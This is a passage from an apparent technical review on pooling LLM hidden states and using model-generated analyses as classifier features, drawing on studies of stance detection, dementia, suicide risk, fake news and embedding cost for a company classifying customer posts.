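Averaged hidden states from the generated text also scored higher than those from the prompt, at 0.410 against 0.184. The caption was all the model had been told about the scene, so the gain must come from what the model added or made easier to extract. Averaging did not help with the prompt, where states near the end did about as well as the mean. Early states in a prompt cannot use the text that follows, and including them in the mean can dilute the information in later states.

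The last generated token did particularly badly. For each caption, Wang and colleagues ranked the other captions by similarity and recorded the rank of the first one that was among its ten closest visual matches. The median rank was 7 with the average over the generated text, 19 with the last token of the caption and 39 with the last generated token. But a limit of 128 tokens cut the generated texts off midway. The published example, about a closed power station in Dublin, stops at "Now", the first word of a new sentence, so the hidden state there is used to predict how that sentence continues. The experiment therefore doesn't test final-token pooling on a finished analysis, and the company's vectors could be much better than this result suggests. The figure for the best single position doesn't show how good they are either, because the same position falls on a full stop in one text and in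 the middle of a phrase in another.

The hidden state also depends on what the model is doing at that point in the text. Alignment changed as Qwen moved from a generic opening to repeating the prompt, recalling facts and describing the scene. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of an answer, alignment rose sharply at that phrase, before any word about the scene had appeared. If some analyses end in a conclusion and others in an offer of further help, their final hidden states would come from different phases of writing.

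Wang and colleagues also had Qwen and a weaker model, OLMo3-7B-Think, process each other's text. When Qwen processed OLMo's text, averaging helped at first and then hurt. OLMo had placed the Dublin power station in Ontario, and they suggest that later text clashed with what Qwen represented about the subject. OLMo's states for Qwen's text aligned better than its states for its own. A company that generates analyses with a closed model can evidently use an open one to read them, but the quality of the text matters.

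Averaging can also appear to improve the match between unrelated data, because the usual alignment score is too high when the vectors are long and the samples are few. That score rose when Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averaged vectors, or shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images. The figures above use a corrected score, under which shuffling removes the advantage of averaging.

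An alignment score covers all pairs of texts equally and uses no labels, so even a correct score doesn't measure classification accuracy. In a high-scoring set of vectors, a sarcastic post about deleted photos might lie beside a sincere one because both are about photos. A classifier has to tell them apart, and might do so using numbers in the vectors that barely affect the score.

### Answers as vectors

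An older study, *Answer is All You Need* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to the company's purpose. It treated an instruction as a question about a text and built the text's vector from the model's answer. "I love cats" and "I love dogs" should get similar vectors if the question is whether the author loves animals, and different ones if the question is which animals. On tests of this ability with Llama 2 chat models, averaging hidden states over the answer worked better than averaging them over the prompt, and averaging over both was no better than using the answer alone.

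Embedding the answer's text with a small, separate model worked better still. On all three language models in that comparison, it beat every method that used the language model's own states. The result covers only those models and tests, but it is a reason for the company to try the simpler option of embedding the text of its analyses.

Peng and colleagues then trained a model, InBedder, on about 200,000 questions with answers that averaged 2.89 words. In this model, the best hidden state was the one at the end of the prompt, which predicts the first word of the answer. A model that has learned to answer immediately must have the answer ready at that point. Chat models often begin with filler such as "Based on the input provided", and leaving the states for that filler out of the average improved the results slightly.

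### Pooling rules in trained classifiers

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested six pooling rules using labelled data. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that test what can be read from hidden states, on every layer of three Llama 3 models, and tried twelve kinds of classifier. The models processed film reviews and short emotional texts without generating any text. One pooling rule joined the mean, maximum and minimum of each number in the hidden state across tokens into a vector three times as long.

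In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) gave seven models requests, some of them harmful, and the models reasoned before responding. They used a probe to predict, from the hidden states in the prompt and the reasoning, whether the response would be harmful. They evaluated the probe by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Yousefiramandi and Cooney also compared pooling rules for their patent classifiers, whose training had changed the language model too.

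| Task | Last token | Pooled over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, SST-2 (Di Palma and colleagues, 8B model) | 95.3% accuracy | 96.1% (mean, max and min joined) |
| Film reviews, IMDB (same) | 92.7% | 95.8% (joined) |
| Film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes (same) | 91.8% | 92.0% (mean) |
| Six emotions (same) | 68.9% | 86.9% (joined) |
| Patents, five classes (Yousefiramandi and Cooney) | 0.853 F1 | 0.864 (mean) |
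| Patents, 14 classes (same) | 0.866 F1 | 0.851 (mean) |
| Harmful response to come (Chrabąszcz and colleagues) | 72.0% AUROC | 91.3% (mean), 92.5% (max) |

Most of the differences are small. On Rotten Tomatoes, the gap is two reviews out of 1,066, which is well within what chance could produce, since Di Palma and colleagues chose the best of many combinations by test score. The differences are larger on the emotion task and in predicting harmful responses.

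Part of the gap in the second of these comes from the training data. Chrabąszcz and colleagues often trained their probes on ready-made, templated texts and then tested them on real reasoning. When they trained on the models' own reasoning, as the company would, the last token averaged 85.5 per cent over the seven models and mean pooling 95.4, so a gap of about ten points remained even under the conditions that suit the last token best. When they trained on templates that contained only a response, the last token fell to 53.3, barely above guessing, while mean pooling still reached 84.4. The last state seems to depend much more on the exact form of the text than the average does.

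The study also found that the probe's predicted probability, when computed from single states, changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. If the company's states behave the same way, reading one position too early could change the label of many posts. Appending the same closing marker to every analysis should reduce this problem, but the study didn't test that.

One of the rules Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested puts a special trainable token in front of the text and reads the hidden state there. It failed, with an F1 of 0.301 on one dataset and zero on the other. Under one-way attention, a token in front of the text cannot attend to any of it, so its state is the same for every patent.

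### Learning which tokens and layers to use

Instead of fixing a rule, one can let the classifier learn it. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, did this with frozen models, again reading input texts and not generated analyses. In the simpler version, each token's state *h*ᵢ gets a score from a trained list of weights *w*, and the scores determine how much each token counts:

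*s*ᵢ = tanh(*w*·*h*ᵢ),  αᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ),  pooled vector = Σ αᵢ*h*ᵢ

The same step then combines the vectors from all the layers. A larger version uses a small attention network for both steps. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, F1 on toxic chat messages was 73.5 with fixed pooling, 80.5 with learned scores and 84.5 with the attention network. Accuracy on the six emotions was 69.2, 84.6 and 87.7 per cent, in the same order.

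On the emotion task, the advantage of pooling over the last token seems to depend on finding the right layer. Di Palma and colleagues, who had used the same model and data as Meyoyan and Del Corro, reached 69.4 per cent with their best last-token probe and 82.2 per cent with their best pooled probe, which used one of the first layers. Meyoyan and Del Corro's fixed pooling over all tokens and all layers was no better than the last token. States in the first layers are still close to the individual words, and a short text about an emotion often names it, so counting words might work fairly well on this task.

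The middle layers were best for classifying reviews as positive or negative. The learned weights for detecting toxic messages were spread over roughly the last third of the layers. Wang and colleagues found that late layers were best for generated text and intermediate layers for prompts, and that averaging over layers didn't improve on the best single layer. A layer that works for one task or type of text is therefore a poor guess for another.

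Learned selection adds about 100,000 trainable values in the scoring version and about 35 million in the attention network. The smallest dataset Meyoyan and Del Corro used had 7,000 examples. With 1,000 labelled posts, the company would have more reason to worry about overfitting with either version than with its logistic regression, which has 4,097 trainable values.

### Why the best rule depends on the task

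Suppose one number in the hidden states is 5 at any token that mentions sarcasm and 0 everywhere else. If a 50-token analysis mentions sarcasm once, the mean is 0.1, which other variation can easily obscure, while the maximum is 5. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives this reason for max pooling, on the assumption that the presence of a feature such as negation or conflict is more informative than the average context. But the maximum is also 5 if the analysis says that the post is *not* sarcastic. The final token's hidden state could handle that case better, because attention can combine "not" and "sarcastic" before the text ends, but it could do worse if neither word helps to predict the next token.

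How well the final token's state works depends on whether the relevant information sits in a few words, is spread over the text or depends on how the words fit together. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, which scored company texts for environmental, social and governance content, the last token worked best for environmental content and max pooling worked best for the other two. Next-word prediction is the extreme case of a task that favours the last token. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), the correct word was among Llama 3 8B's top ten guesses 90.6 per cent of the time when using the last state and 56.0 per cent when using the average.

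The best pooling method also depends on how the model was trained. In *Text2Token* (2025), a model trained with the study's own method did better with final-token pooling, while LLM2Vec, an earlier embedding model, did better with mean pooling. A classifier should also use the same pooling method in training and in use. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a probe trained on averaged states but applied to new texts with max pooling was never better than using the last token.

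*PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 such rules, including averages over only the content words and over only the named entities. The company doesn't need to try them all. If it saves the states for its labelled posts, it can compare the last token, the mean and the maximum over the analysis with little extra computation, as long as it chooses between them on the validation set.

### What the state may mix together

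The hidden state at the end of an analysis may reflect the verdict, topic, tone, length, formatting and expected next token in the same 4,096 numbers. The top-layer state must contain information about the expected next token, because the model computes its prediction from that state. Researchers have measured some of the other properties, but mostly at the end of a prompt or input text rather than a finished analysis.

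The last-token probes of Di Palma and colleagues are good evidence that the final token's hidden state contains information about tone. They distinguished positive from negative reviews with over 90 per cent accuracy, but did much worse on the six emotions. The evidence for topic is less clear. Zhang and colleagues grouped newsgroup posts by subject using Llama 2's plain last-token states and scored 16 out of 100, which rose to 31 with the one-word prompt. This test relied on similarity without labels, so a trained classifier might recover more.

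As in the Bank of England study, the model's own verdict can be read from the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asks for one. The verdict should be at least as easy to read after an analysis that has just stated it, but none of these studies measured this. Measuring how much of a classifier's success comes from the verdict requires a separate test.

The final token's hidden state contains clear information about the prompt's formatting. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) put 1,000 examples from each of 31 tasks into ten prompt formats, which differed in ways that have no bearing on the answer, and saved this state from Llama 2 7B. A classifier given 100 principal components of the state identified the format with at least 98 per cent accuracy on every task.

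None of these studies makes a comparable measurement for length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* corrects for prompt length, but that correction doesn't show how much of the length could be read from the hidden state.

A probe can recover the format even if a complaint classifier doesn't use it. The classifier will use the format if it correlates with the labels in the training set. If the model tends to answer angry posts with a bulleted list and friendly ones with a single paragraph, a logistic regression on the final token's hidden state could sort the posts partly by layout. It would then lose accuracy if someone changed the prompt to ask for plain paragraphs. The company can check for this by measuring how well a classifier trained only on layout and length predicts complaints.

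## Whether generated analyses improve classification

A feature vector can mix verdict, tone and layout and still help to sort posts, which is all the predictive claim requires. A test should compare a classifier that has the analyses with one that lacks them, and also with the language model's own verdict. Without the second comparison, the company might spend weeks building a classifier that does what the model already does when asked.

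### Stance detection with a second model

Gatto and colleagues tested generated analyses as classifier input in 2023, when the idea was new. Their task was stance detection, deciding whether a tweet is for, against or neutral towards a given topic. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) each tweet with one worked example, and it wrote an analysis containing its reasoning and a label in square brackets. They then trained Twitter-RoBERTa, a small language model pretrained on tweets, to predict the human label from the tweet, the analysis, or both joined together, and reported a score for each input.

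One of their collections, Tweet-Stance, covers Hillary Clinton, feminism, abortion, atheism and climate change, with 2,620 tweets for training and 1,249 for testing. The other two concern Joe Biden and Donald Trump in the 2020 election, each with 875 tweets for training and 375 for testing. They repeated the experiment with two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B, as the writers of the analyses. The scores are F1:

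| Input | Tweet-Stance | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 69.0 | 73.9 | 79.1 |
| ChatGPT's own verdict, no classifier | 70.2 | 50.6 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT's analysis | 75.7 | 71.3 | 81.5 |
| Tweet and ChatGPT's analysis | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama 2's analysis | 69.3 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Tweet and Llama 2's analysis | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Falcon's analysis | 66.5 | 53.0 | 61.9 |
| Tweet and Falcon's analysis | 65.3 | 76.0 | 76.8 |

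On Tweet-Stance, using ChatGPT's analyses raised the classifier's score 7.3 points above the tweet-only score and almost as far above the score of ChatGPT's own verdicts. The gain varied by topic. With both the tweet and the analysis as input, F1 rose from 59.0 to 78.7 on tweets about Clinton and from 56.6 to 70.6 on tweets about feminism, but barely changed on tweets about abortion (64.0 to 63.8).

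Gatto and colleagues also examined the 175 tweets that the combined classifier got right and ChatGPT got wrong, 131 of which ChatGPT had labelled neutral. They read 20 of the rest, all tweets in favour of their topic that ChatGPT had labelled as against it. In nine, the reasoning was sound and only the label was wrong. For example, ChatGPT explained that a tweet opposed Jeb Bush and supported Clinton, then answered "NO". The other 11 were about climate change, where the meaning of "in favour" is unclear. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn what the annotators meant by it, but ChatGPT had only one example in its prompt.

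That explanation also weakens the evidence that ChatGPT's reasons helped. Its analyses included its verdict, and the study did not test a classifier that received only the tweet and the verdict. Some of the 7.3 points may come from combining a decent verdict with the annotators' habits, which would have required only a one-word verdict for each tweet.

On the Biden tweets, ChatGPT's verdicts were poor, partly because it treated remarks about other Democrats as opinions about Biden. The classifier did worse with ChatGPT's analyses alone than with the tweets alone, but it did best with both. The combined score hardly depended on which model wrote the analyses. Even Falcon's helped a little, though they were nearly useless without the tweet. These gains of two or three points may be luck, since they amount to roughly a dozen of the 375 test tweets. In the other five comparisons, the classifier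 did worse with Falcon's analyses added than with the tweet alone.

Twitter-RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the analyses as text and did not use ChatGPT's hidden states. The study therefore supports giving an analysis to a second model, but it doesn't test final-token pooling.

### Reasoning before a verdict

Reasoning might also improve the verdict of the model that writes it. Guo and colleagues tested this without training any classifier. They compared seven ways of getting a label from the same model: a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, a majority vote over several chains of reasoning, a search through a tree of partial arguments, a search through a graph of partial arguments, a vote over separate cues, and long reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens. The number of models is ten in the abstract but nine in the tables, four small and five large. The researchers ran every combination five times,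 on five test collections ranging from 500 questions to 7,600 news items.

They say the large models typically gain 1 to 3 per cent from step-by-step reasoning and majority voting. The averages below, calculated from their macro F1 scores for those five models, are mostly at the bottom of that range or below it. Each figure is the change in points compared with a direct answer.

| Task | Step by step | Majority vote | Long reasoning | Tree search |
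|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.4 | −6.6 |
| Question types (TREC-QC) | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.1 | −9.8 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −4.4 |
| Irony (SemEval-2018) | −0.4 | +0.2 | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| Sarcasm (iSarcasmEval) | +1.3 | +2.4 | +5.1 | +2.6 |
| All five | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.9 | −3.8 |

The average gain from step-by-step reasoning came entirely from one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Across the other four, step-by-step reasoning lowered the score by 0.3 points on average. The score of GPT-5.2, the strongest of the nine models, barely changed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 79.3 to 74.8 on irony. Among the small models, Llama 3.1 8B lost eight points on irony and ten on sarcasm. Tree search lowered scores most on tasks that need little interpretation, such as classifying news topics, where GPT-4o mini fell from 82.8 to 48.0.

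Sarcasm detection was the task that benefited from long reasoning, with Kimi K2's score rising from 56.4 to 68.9. That is encouraging for the company, whose difficult posts are like the one about deleted photos. But some of the largest improvements on sarcasm started from very low scores. Gemma 3 4B's direct answers were right 28.6 per cent of the time on a choice between two labels, far below what random guessing would achieve, so it was evidently overusing one of them. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy to 50.1 per cent. A company with labelled posts can correct a bias like that without generating any reasoning, by training a classifier on the model's scores for the two labels, as in the Bank of England study.

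### Dementia in recorded speech

Of the studies here that classify texts or people, *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?* (Wang, Rezaii and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the company's procedure. The researchers gave recordings of people speaking, along with transcripts, to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open-weight model that accepts sound and text. Their simplest classifier was a small neural network trained on the model's hidden states, averaged over the input, with no generated text.

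For the version with reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash first wrote rationales for the training cases, and Qwen learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Qwen for correct labels in the right format. Qwen then wrote its own rationale for each speaker, and the small network received the average of the top-layer states over the input and the rationale.

The classifiers' scores are AUCs, the same measure as the AUROC used earlier for harmful responses. On the ADReSS dataset, the classifier with rationales scored 93.6 per cent, against 88.9 for the simple one. On LEADS, a study of early-onset Alzheimer's disease with more than 300 participants, it was worse at separating impaired people from healthy ones (91.3 against 94.4) and at classification into three classes (84.7 against 88.7), but slightly better at telling Alzheimer's from other impairments (86.3 against 83.9). The LEADS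 scores varied by six points or more between the ten splits of the data, so none of these LEADS differences is reliable.

Older methods remained competitive. A system combining BERT, a small language model from 2018, with the speech recogniser Whisper scored 94.1 on ADReSS and 96.3 on LEADS. On LEADS, a larger Qwen model without rationales scored 96.6, the highest of the systems tested on the same splits.

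Rationales may have helped more when the classifier was tested on unfamiliar data. When trained on LEADS and tested on ADReSS, the simple classifier scored 78.2 and the version with rationales scored 82.3. When trained on ADReSS and tested on LEADS, they scored 77.5 and 85.3, though the variation was large here too. A company whose customers change how they write might care more about these gains than about a point or two on familiar posts.

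The version with a rationale used a Qwen already trained on dementia cases, while the version without one used Qwen as released. To separate the effect of the rationale from that of the training, the dementia study would have needed to test the specially trained model's hidden states without a rationale. In a different but fair comparison using the same specially trained model, the network on the hidden states beat Qwen's own label probabilities by 3.1 points on ADReSS and 5.1 on LEADS.

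The study also illustrates the risk of label leakage, in which features contain information about the correct label that wouldn't be available in real use. Gemini was given the diagnosis when it wrote its rationales for training, and was told not to mention it. As a check, Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on those rationales for LEADS and got an AUC of 100 per cent for separating impaired from healthy people. They took this as a sign that the rationales agreed with the labels. It also means that a classifier evaluated on analyses written with knowledge of the answer is likely to get a very high score that doesn't measure how well it would work in real use.

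### Suicide risk and depression

Two teams worked on recordings from the same competition. In the recordings, 600 Chinese adolescents answered a question about coping with extreme distress, described a picture of a face and read a fable aloud. Half were at risk of suicide according to a standard interview. The organisers assigned 400 people to training, 100 to development and 100 to the final test.

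Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o summarise anything in a transcript that might bear on suicidal thoughts, then trained a Chinese version of BERT on the summaries. For the question about distress, accuracy on the development set was 73 per cent with GPT-4o's summaries, 64 per cent with Qwen-Plus's and 57 per cent with the raw transcripts. For the picture task, GPT-4o's summaries raised accuracy from 56 to 57 per cent.

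The 73 per cent is the best result from many combinations tried on 100 people, and the study has no test result for that classifier. A related system that combined speech with Qwen-Plus summaries fell from 68 per cent on the development set to 54 on the test set, below the organisers' 61 per cent baseline. A second system, with GPT-4o summaries, fell from 61 to 47, which is no better than guessing. Kim and colleagues suspect that the people in the two sets differed, or that the classifiers had overfitted. Either way, the 16-point gain is weak evidence that the summaries would help with new people.

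In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked for much less text. DeepSeek-R1 answered five yes-or-no questions about each transcript and quoted the words that supported each "yes". The questions covered self-harm, conflict with family or friends, support from others, destructive ways of coping, and exercise. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, received only the five answers, coded as ones and zeros. In ten-fold cross-validation, it reached 65.2 per cent accuracy on the question about distress, compared with 61.0 per cent for the best classifier that used the transcript directly and 62.2 per cent for the best one that used the sound of the voice.

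Gao and colleagues won the competition with a vote among seven classifiers, which scored 74 per cent on the test set. A vote among six sound-based classifiers had scored 54 per cent. For the winning vote, they dropped one of those six and added a transcript classifier and DeepSeek's indicators, which they gave extra weight, so the results don't show how much each addition contributed. Still, five fixed questions leave a classifier much less to overfit than a free summary does. The company could ask similar questions about each post, such as whether it mentions lost data, whether it describes a repeated problem, and whether its praise is literal.

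The depression study by Kim et al. is far larger, with 100,960 social media posts. It compares using GPT-5.5 to label each post directly with using it to describe the writer's mental state in one or two sentences. A separate embedding model turned these descriptions into vectors for ordinary classifiers, and did the same with the original posts for comparison.

Replacing the post with GPT-5.5's description raised logistic regression from 83.8 to 88.6 per cent accuracy and a random forest from 85.4 to 87.8, but left a support vector machine almost unchanged (86.2 and 86.1). When Kim et al. kept the original posts and added the frequencies of certain kinds of words, such as pronouns and words for feelings, all three classifiers did better than with the descriptions. Counting words takes very little computation, so this result weakens the case for using generated descriptions.

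When GPT-5.5 classified the posts directly, it scored about 97 per cent, higher than any of the trained classifiers, and the older GPT-4o scored slightly lower. The task may have been easier than it looks, because a classifier could do fairly well by identifying which collection a post came from. All the posts without depression came from two general Reddit collections, where they averaged 341 and 386 words, while the averages in the depression collections ranged from 95 to 253.

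The ranking changed when the task was to grade depression as minimum, mild, moderate or severe in 33,498 posts. Logistic regression on the descriptions did best, with 58 per cent accuracy, slightly ahead of the other features and well ahead of GPT-5.5's own grades. The people who labelled the data set the boundary between "mild" and "moderate" by convention, and a classifier can learn it from examples. The same thing seems to have happened with ChatGPT's verdicts on climate change and Biden. The company may do best by asking a strong model for the label if its labels are as plain as complaint and praise, but a trained classifier is more useful if its staff sort complaints into urgent and routine by house rules.

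### Fake-news detectors that discount the verdict

*FACTGUARD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a false-news detector built on the assumption that a language model can produce useful observations about a news story even if it is a poor judge of whether the story is true. A small BERT-type model encodes the story, a language model's summary of its topic and events, and a second passage in which a language model checks the story against common sense and gives a judgement.

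The detector then has to decide how much weight the advice deserves. It combines the summary and the common-sense passage into two vectors, *f*₁ and *f*₂, and computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each:

advice = [*w*₁*f*₁ ; *w*₂*f*₂]

The semicolon means that the two weighted vectors are joined end to end. During training, an additional objective pushes a predicted weight for the first vector towards zero, because language models are weak at spotting fake news directly. The target for the second vector's weight is the language model's own verdict, 1 for fake and 0 for real. The idea is that the model's analysis is more useful when it has found a contradiction than when it has found nothing wrong. The verdict therefore helps determine how much the analysis counts, but a classifier trained on human labels makes the final decision.

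The table shows macro F1 on two collections, Weibo21 in Chinese and GossipCop in English. ARG is an earlier detector that also learns how much to rely on a model's rationales.

| System | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own verdict | 0.725 | 0.702 |
| BERT on the story alone | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| BERT with rationales | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| ARG | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| FactGuard without the common-sense passage | 0.770 | 0.779 |
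| FactGuard without the learned weighting | 0.778 | 0.780 |
| FactGuard | 0.801 | 0.805 |

GPT-3.5 was a worse classifier than BERT on both collections, yet its rationales improved BERT by 1.4 and 1.2 points. FactGuard's results suggest that most of the benefit depends on the weighting. The common-sense passage added 0.8 points on Weibo21 and 0.1 on GossipCop without weighting, and 3.1 and 2.6 with it. These figures come from a single random seed, and differences this small could change with another. But they fit the results with Falcon, where a classifier had no special means of discounting bad analyses and usually performed worse as a result.

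### Embedding models that reason first

Search engine developers have also had models write a few lines about a query or document before computing its vector. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Matters*, describe two ways this can fail, which they call reasoning collapse. A model trained only to produce embeddings can lose the ability to write, and nearly all the output of their starting model was empty, repetitive or incoherent. A model can also write fluently but unhelpfully, for instance by confusing coral reefs with the Coral Reef Casino. Their method, CoFree, first retrains the model to write and then rewards reasoning that separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones. It takes its vector from the final token, and its 4-billion-parameter version scored 40.8 on 22 search datasets, against 38.0 for the starting model. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*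 (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to reason does not by itself give better vectors. The study made embedding models from four pairs of language models, where one of each pair had received reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the differences across three benchmarks ranged from −0.26 to +0.67 points. None of these models wrote any reasoning before computing a vector, so the study compared starting models and did not test whether a written analysis would help.

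### What the comparisons hold constant

Most of these experiments change something besides the analysis, and few of them read hidden states.

| Study | Comparison with and without generated text | What uses the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gatto and colleagues | Same classifier, retrained for each input | Fine-tuned Twitter-RoBERTa |
| Guo and colleagues | Same language model | The model itself, in its verdict |
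| Wang and colleagues (dementia) | Same base model, but extra training in the version with rationales | Small network on averaged hidden states |
| Kim and colleagues (suicide risk) | Same classifier; the summary replaces the transcript | Fine-tuned Chinese BERT |
| Gao and colleagues | Different features and classifiers | Random forest on five yes-or-no answers |
| Kim et al. (depression) | Same embedding model and classifiers; the description replaces the post | Classifiers on text embeddings |
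| He and colleagues | Same detector with one input removed | Small encoder with learned weights |
| Gong and colleagues | Same frozen encoders | Search by vector similarity |

The last of these is the best controlled. Gong and colleagues gave six embedding models the original texts with or without reasoning written by another model, and did not change the embedding models' weights. CoFree's reasoning improved search results on all six, by 1.75 to 2.94 points, and did better than repeating the input or adding filler of the same length. Reasoning from another system, UME-R1, made results worse on five of the six. Depending on its quality, added text can therefore improve or worsen the vectors of a model that was not trained to use it, at least for search.

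None of these studies isolates the company's procedure, which applies logistic regression to the hidden state at the final token of an analysis written by a frozen model. A clean test would change only where the hidden state is taken, from the end of the prompt to the end of the analysis. It should also include the model's own verdict, since that was the strongest baseline in the depression study.

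The test set would have to be large enough to detect a gain of the usual size. Since both classifiers sort the same posts, only the posts on which exactly one of them is right matter. If *b* is the number that only the classifier with analyses gets right, and *c* the number that only the other one gets right, then for *n* test posts:

gain = (*b* − *c*) / *n*  and  *z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

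A *z* above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose the classifiers differ in this way on one post in ten. With 1,000 test posts, a gain of three percentage points could mean *b* = 65 and *c* = 35, so *z* = 3. With 250 posts, *b* = 16 and *c* = 9 give almost the same gain, but *z* is only 1.4. Under these assumptions, the suicide-risk studies, with 100 people in each test, could not have detected a gain that small.

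### Accuracy against cost

Many of the strategies Guo and colleagues tested used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on news topics, their figures imply that step-by-step reasoning used about 5 times as many, long reasoning 12 times, majority voting 25 times and tree search 80 times. Tree search also had the lowest F1 score, 16 points below that of the direct answer. Long reasoning scored higher than majority voting with about half the tokens.

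They measure efficiency in two ways. The first divides the F1 score by the number of tokens, and by this measure the direct answer won in 18 of 20 cases with small models. It could hardly have lost. A strategy that uses five times the tokens would need five times the score, and a model that already scores 83 can't reach 415. The second measure is more useful, because it asks what the extra tokens bought:

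marginal efficiency = (F1 with reasoning − F1 of direct answer) / (tokens with reasoning − tokens of direct answer)

The company can make the same calculation for its own posts. In the earlier example, classifying a post took 100 tokens without an analysis and 300 with one, including the second pass. For 10,000 posts, that is two million extra tokens. If the analyses raise accuracy by three points, the company classifies 300 more posts correctly, using about 6,700 extra tokens for each. If they raise it by half a point, the average gain from step-by-step reasoning on the large models, each additional correct post takes 40,000 extra tokens. Using 6,700 tokens may be acceptable when a missed complaint means a lost customer, but using 40,000 would need a stronger justification.

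Shorter analyses take less computation to generate. CoFree generates an average of about 39 and 66 tokens per text on its two benchmarks, and its smaller version processes texts at least four times as fast as two other embedding models that reason first. Gatto and colleagues point out that the added computation matters less when there is time to generate the analyses in advance, which is possible for an archive of old posts but not for a live queue.

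The company could also pay for analyses only during training. He and colleagues trained a smaller detector, FactGuard-D, to reproduce the full detector's combined feature vector from the news story alone, so no language model has to write an analysis when FactGuard-D is in use. It scored 0.788 on Weibo21 and 0.790 on GossipCop, keeping about three fifths of the full system's advantage over a version trained only on the stories. Because FactGuard-D receives only the story, everything it uses to classify must be recoverable from that text. The language model's contribution was to help the smaller model learn which features of the text to use.

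## What an accurate classifier shows about the analyses

Suppose the company has trained a classifier on its posts and their generated analyses, and it sorts new posts well. Most of the analyses of complaints mention sarcasm. A manager who reads a few of them may conclude that sarcasm is what makes these posts complaints, or at least that it is why the system labels them so. With R standing for the reason, the argument is:

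1. The classifier is accurate.
2. The classifier uses the analyses.
3. The analyses give R as the reason for the label.
4. So R explains the label.

The premises can all be true and the conclusion false, because an analysis contains more than R. The classifier may use only the closing verdict, in which case it would be just as accurate if the analysis gave a different reason or none. It may use the length or style of the analysis. It may even use R when R is only correlated with what the annotators relied on. For example, if nearly all the sarcastic posts also report lost data, and the annotators based their labels on the lost data, the word "sarcastic" will predict the labels even though sarcasm didn't influence them.

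The conclusion is also ambiguous. It can mean that R led the annotators to choose the label, that R led the language model to its verdict, or that the classifier gives weight to R. Only the last is easy to test, by changing the classifier's input and measuring its accuracy again.

### Subtracting the verdict

Suppose the company trains a classifier on each of four inputs and gets these invented results on the same test posts:

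| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Post | 78% |
| Verdict | 80% |
| Post and verdict | 84% |
| Post and full analysis | 85% |

Adding the full analysis to the post raises the score by seven points, but adding only the one-word verdict raises it by six. The company can therefore credit at most one point to the rest of the analysis. That point may come from the confidence the analysis expresses rather than its reasons, since "clearly a complaint" and "probably a complaint" give the same verdict with different degrees of confidence. A fairer baseline would use the model's probability for each label. The one-point gain may also be due to chance. If the verdict and full-analysis classifiers disagree on 100 of 1,000 test posts, the gain means that the full-analysis classifier is right on 55 of them and the verdict classifier on 45, which gives a *z* of only 1.

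The calculation doesn't prove that the reasons contain no useful information. They may contain much the same information as the verdict, in which case the post and the reasons without the verdict would also score 84. The model may also have reached better verdicts because it wrote its reasons first. To check this, the company could ask for verdicts without any reasoning. If the post and these verdicts scored only 81, the other three points would come from having the model reason before it answered. That would support the predictive claim, but R could still be false.

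Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, turn a similar subtraction into a score. Their baseline is a vacuous rationale, a sentence that merely joins the question to the answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, it states that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. If *b* is the vacuous rationale, *r* the explanation and *y* the answer, the score is

REV = log P(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log P(*y* | *b*)

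where two separately trained models supply the probabilities. If the explanation raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.90, the score is ln(0.90/0.80), or about 0.12. An explanation that adds nothing scores zero. On a set of common-sense questions, two older measures based on accuracy gave vacuous rationales quite high scores, while REV scored them low. But REV can also be positive for a wrong answer, if the explanation adds new support for it.

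Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, judged explanations of a classifier by how well they helped a language model predict its outputs. When the class names were replaced with labels such as "Class_0", the best concept-based explanation simply named the predicted class. When the names were visible, the language model mostly classified the texts by itself, and the quality of the explanations hardly mattered. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods scored 0.712, although one gave words such as "professor" and "scholarship" as evidence against "dentist" and the other gave words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it.

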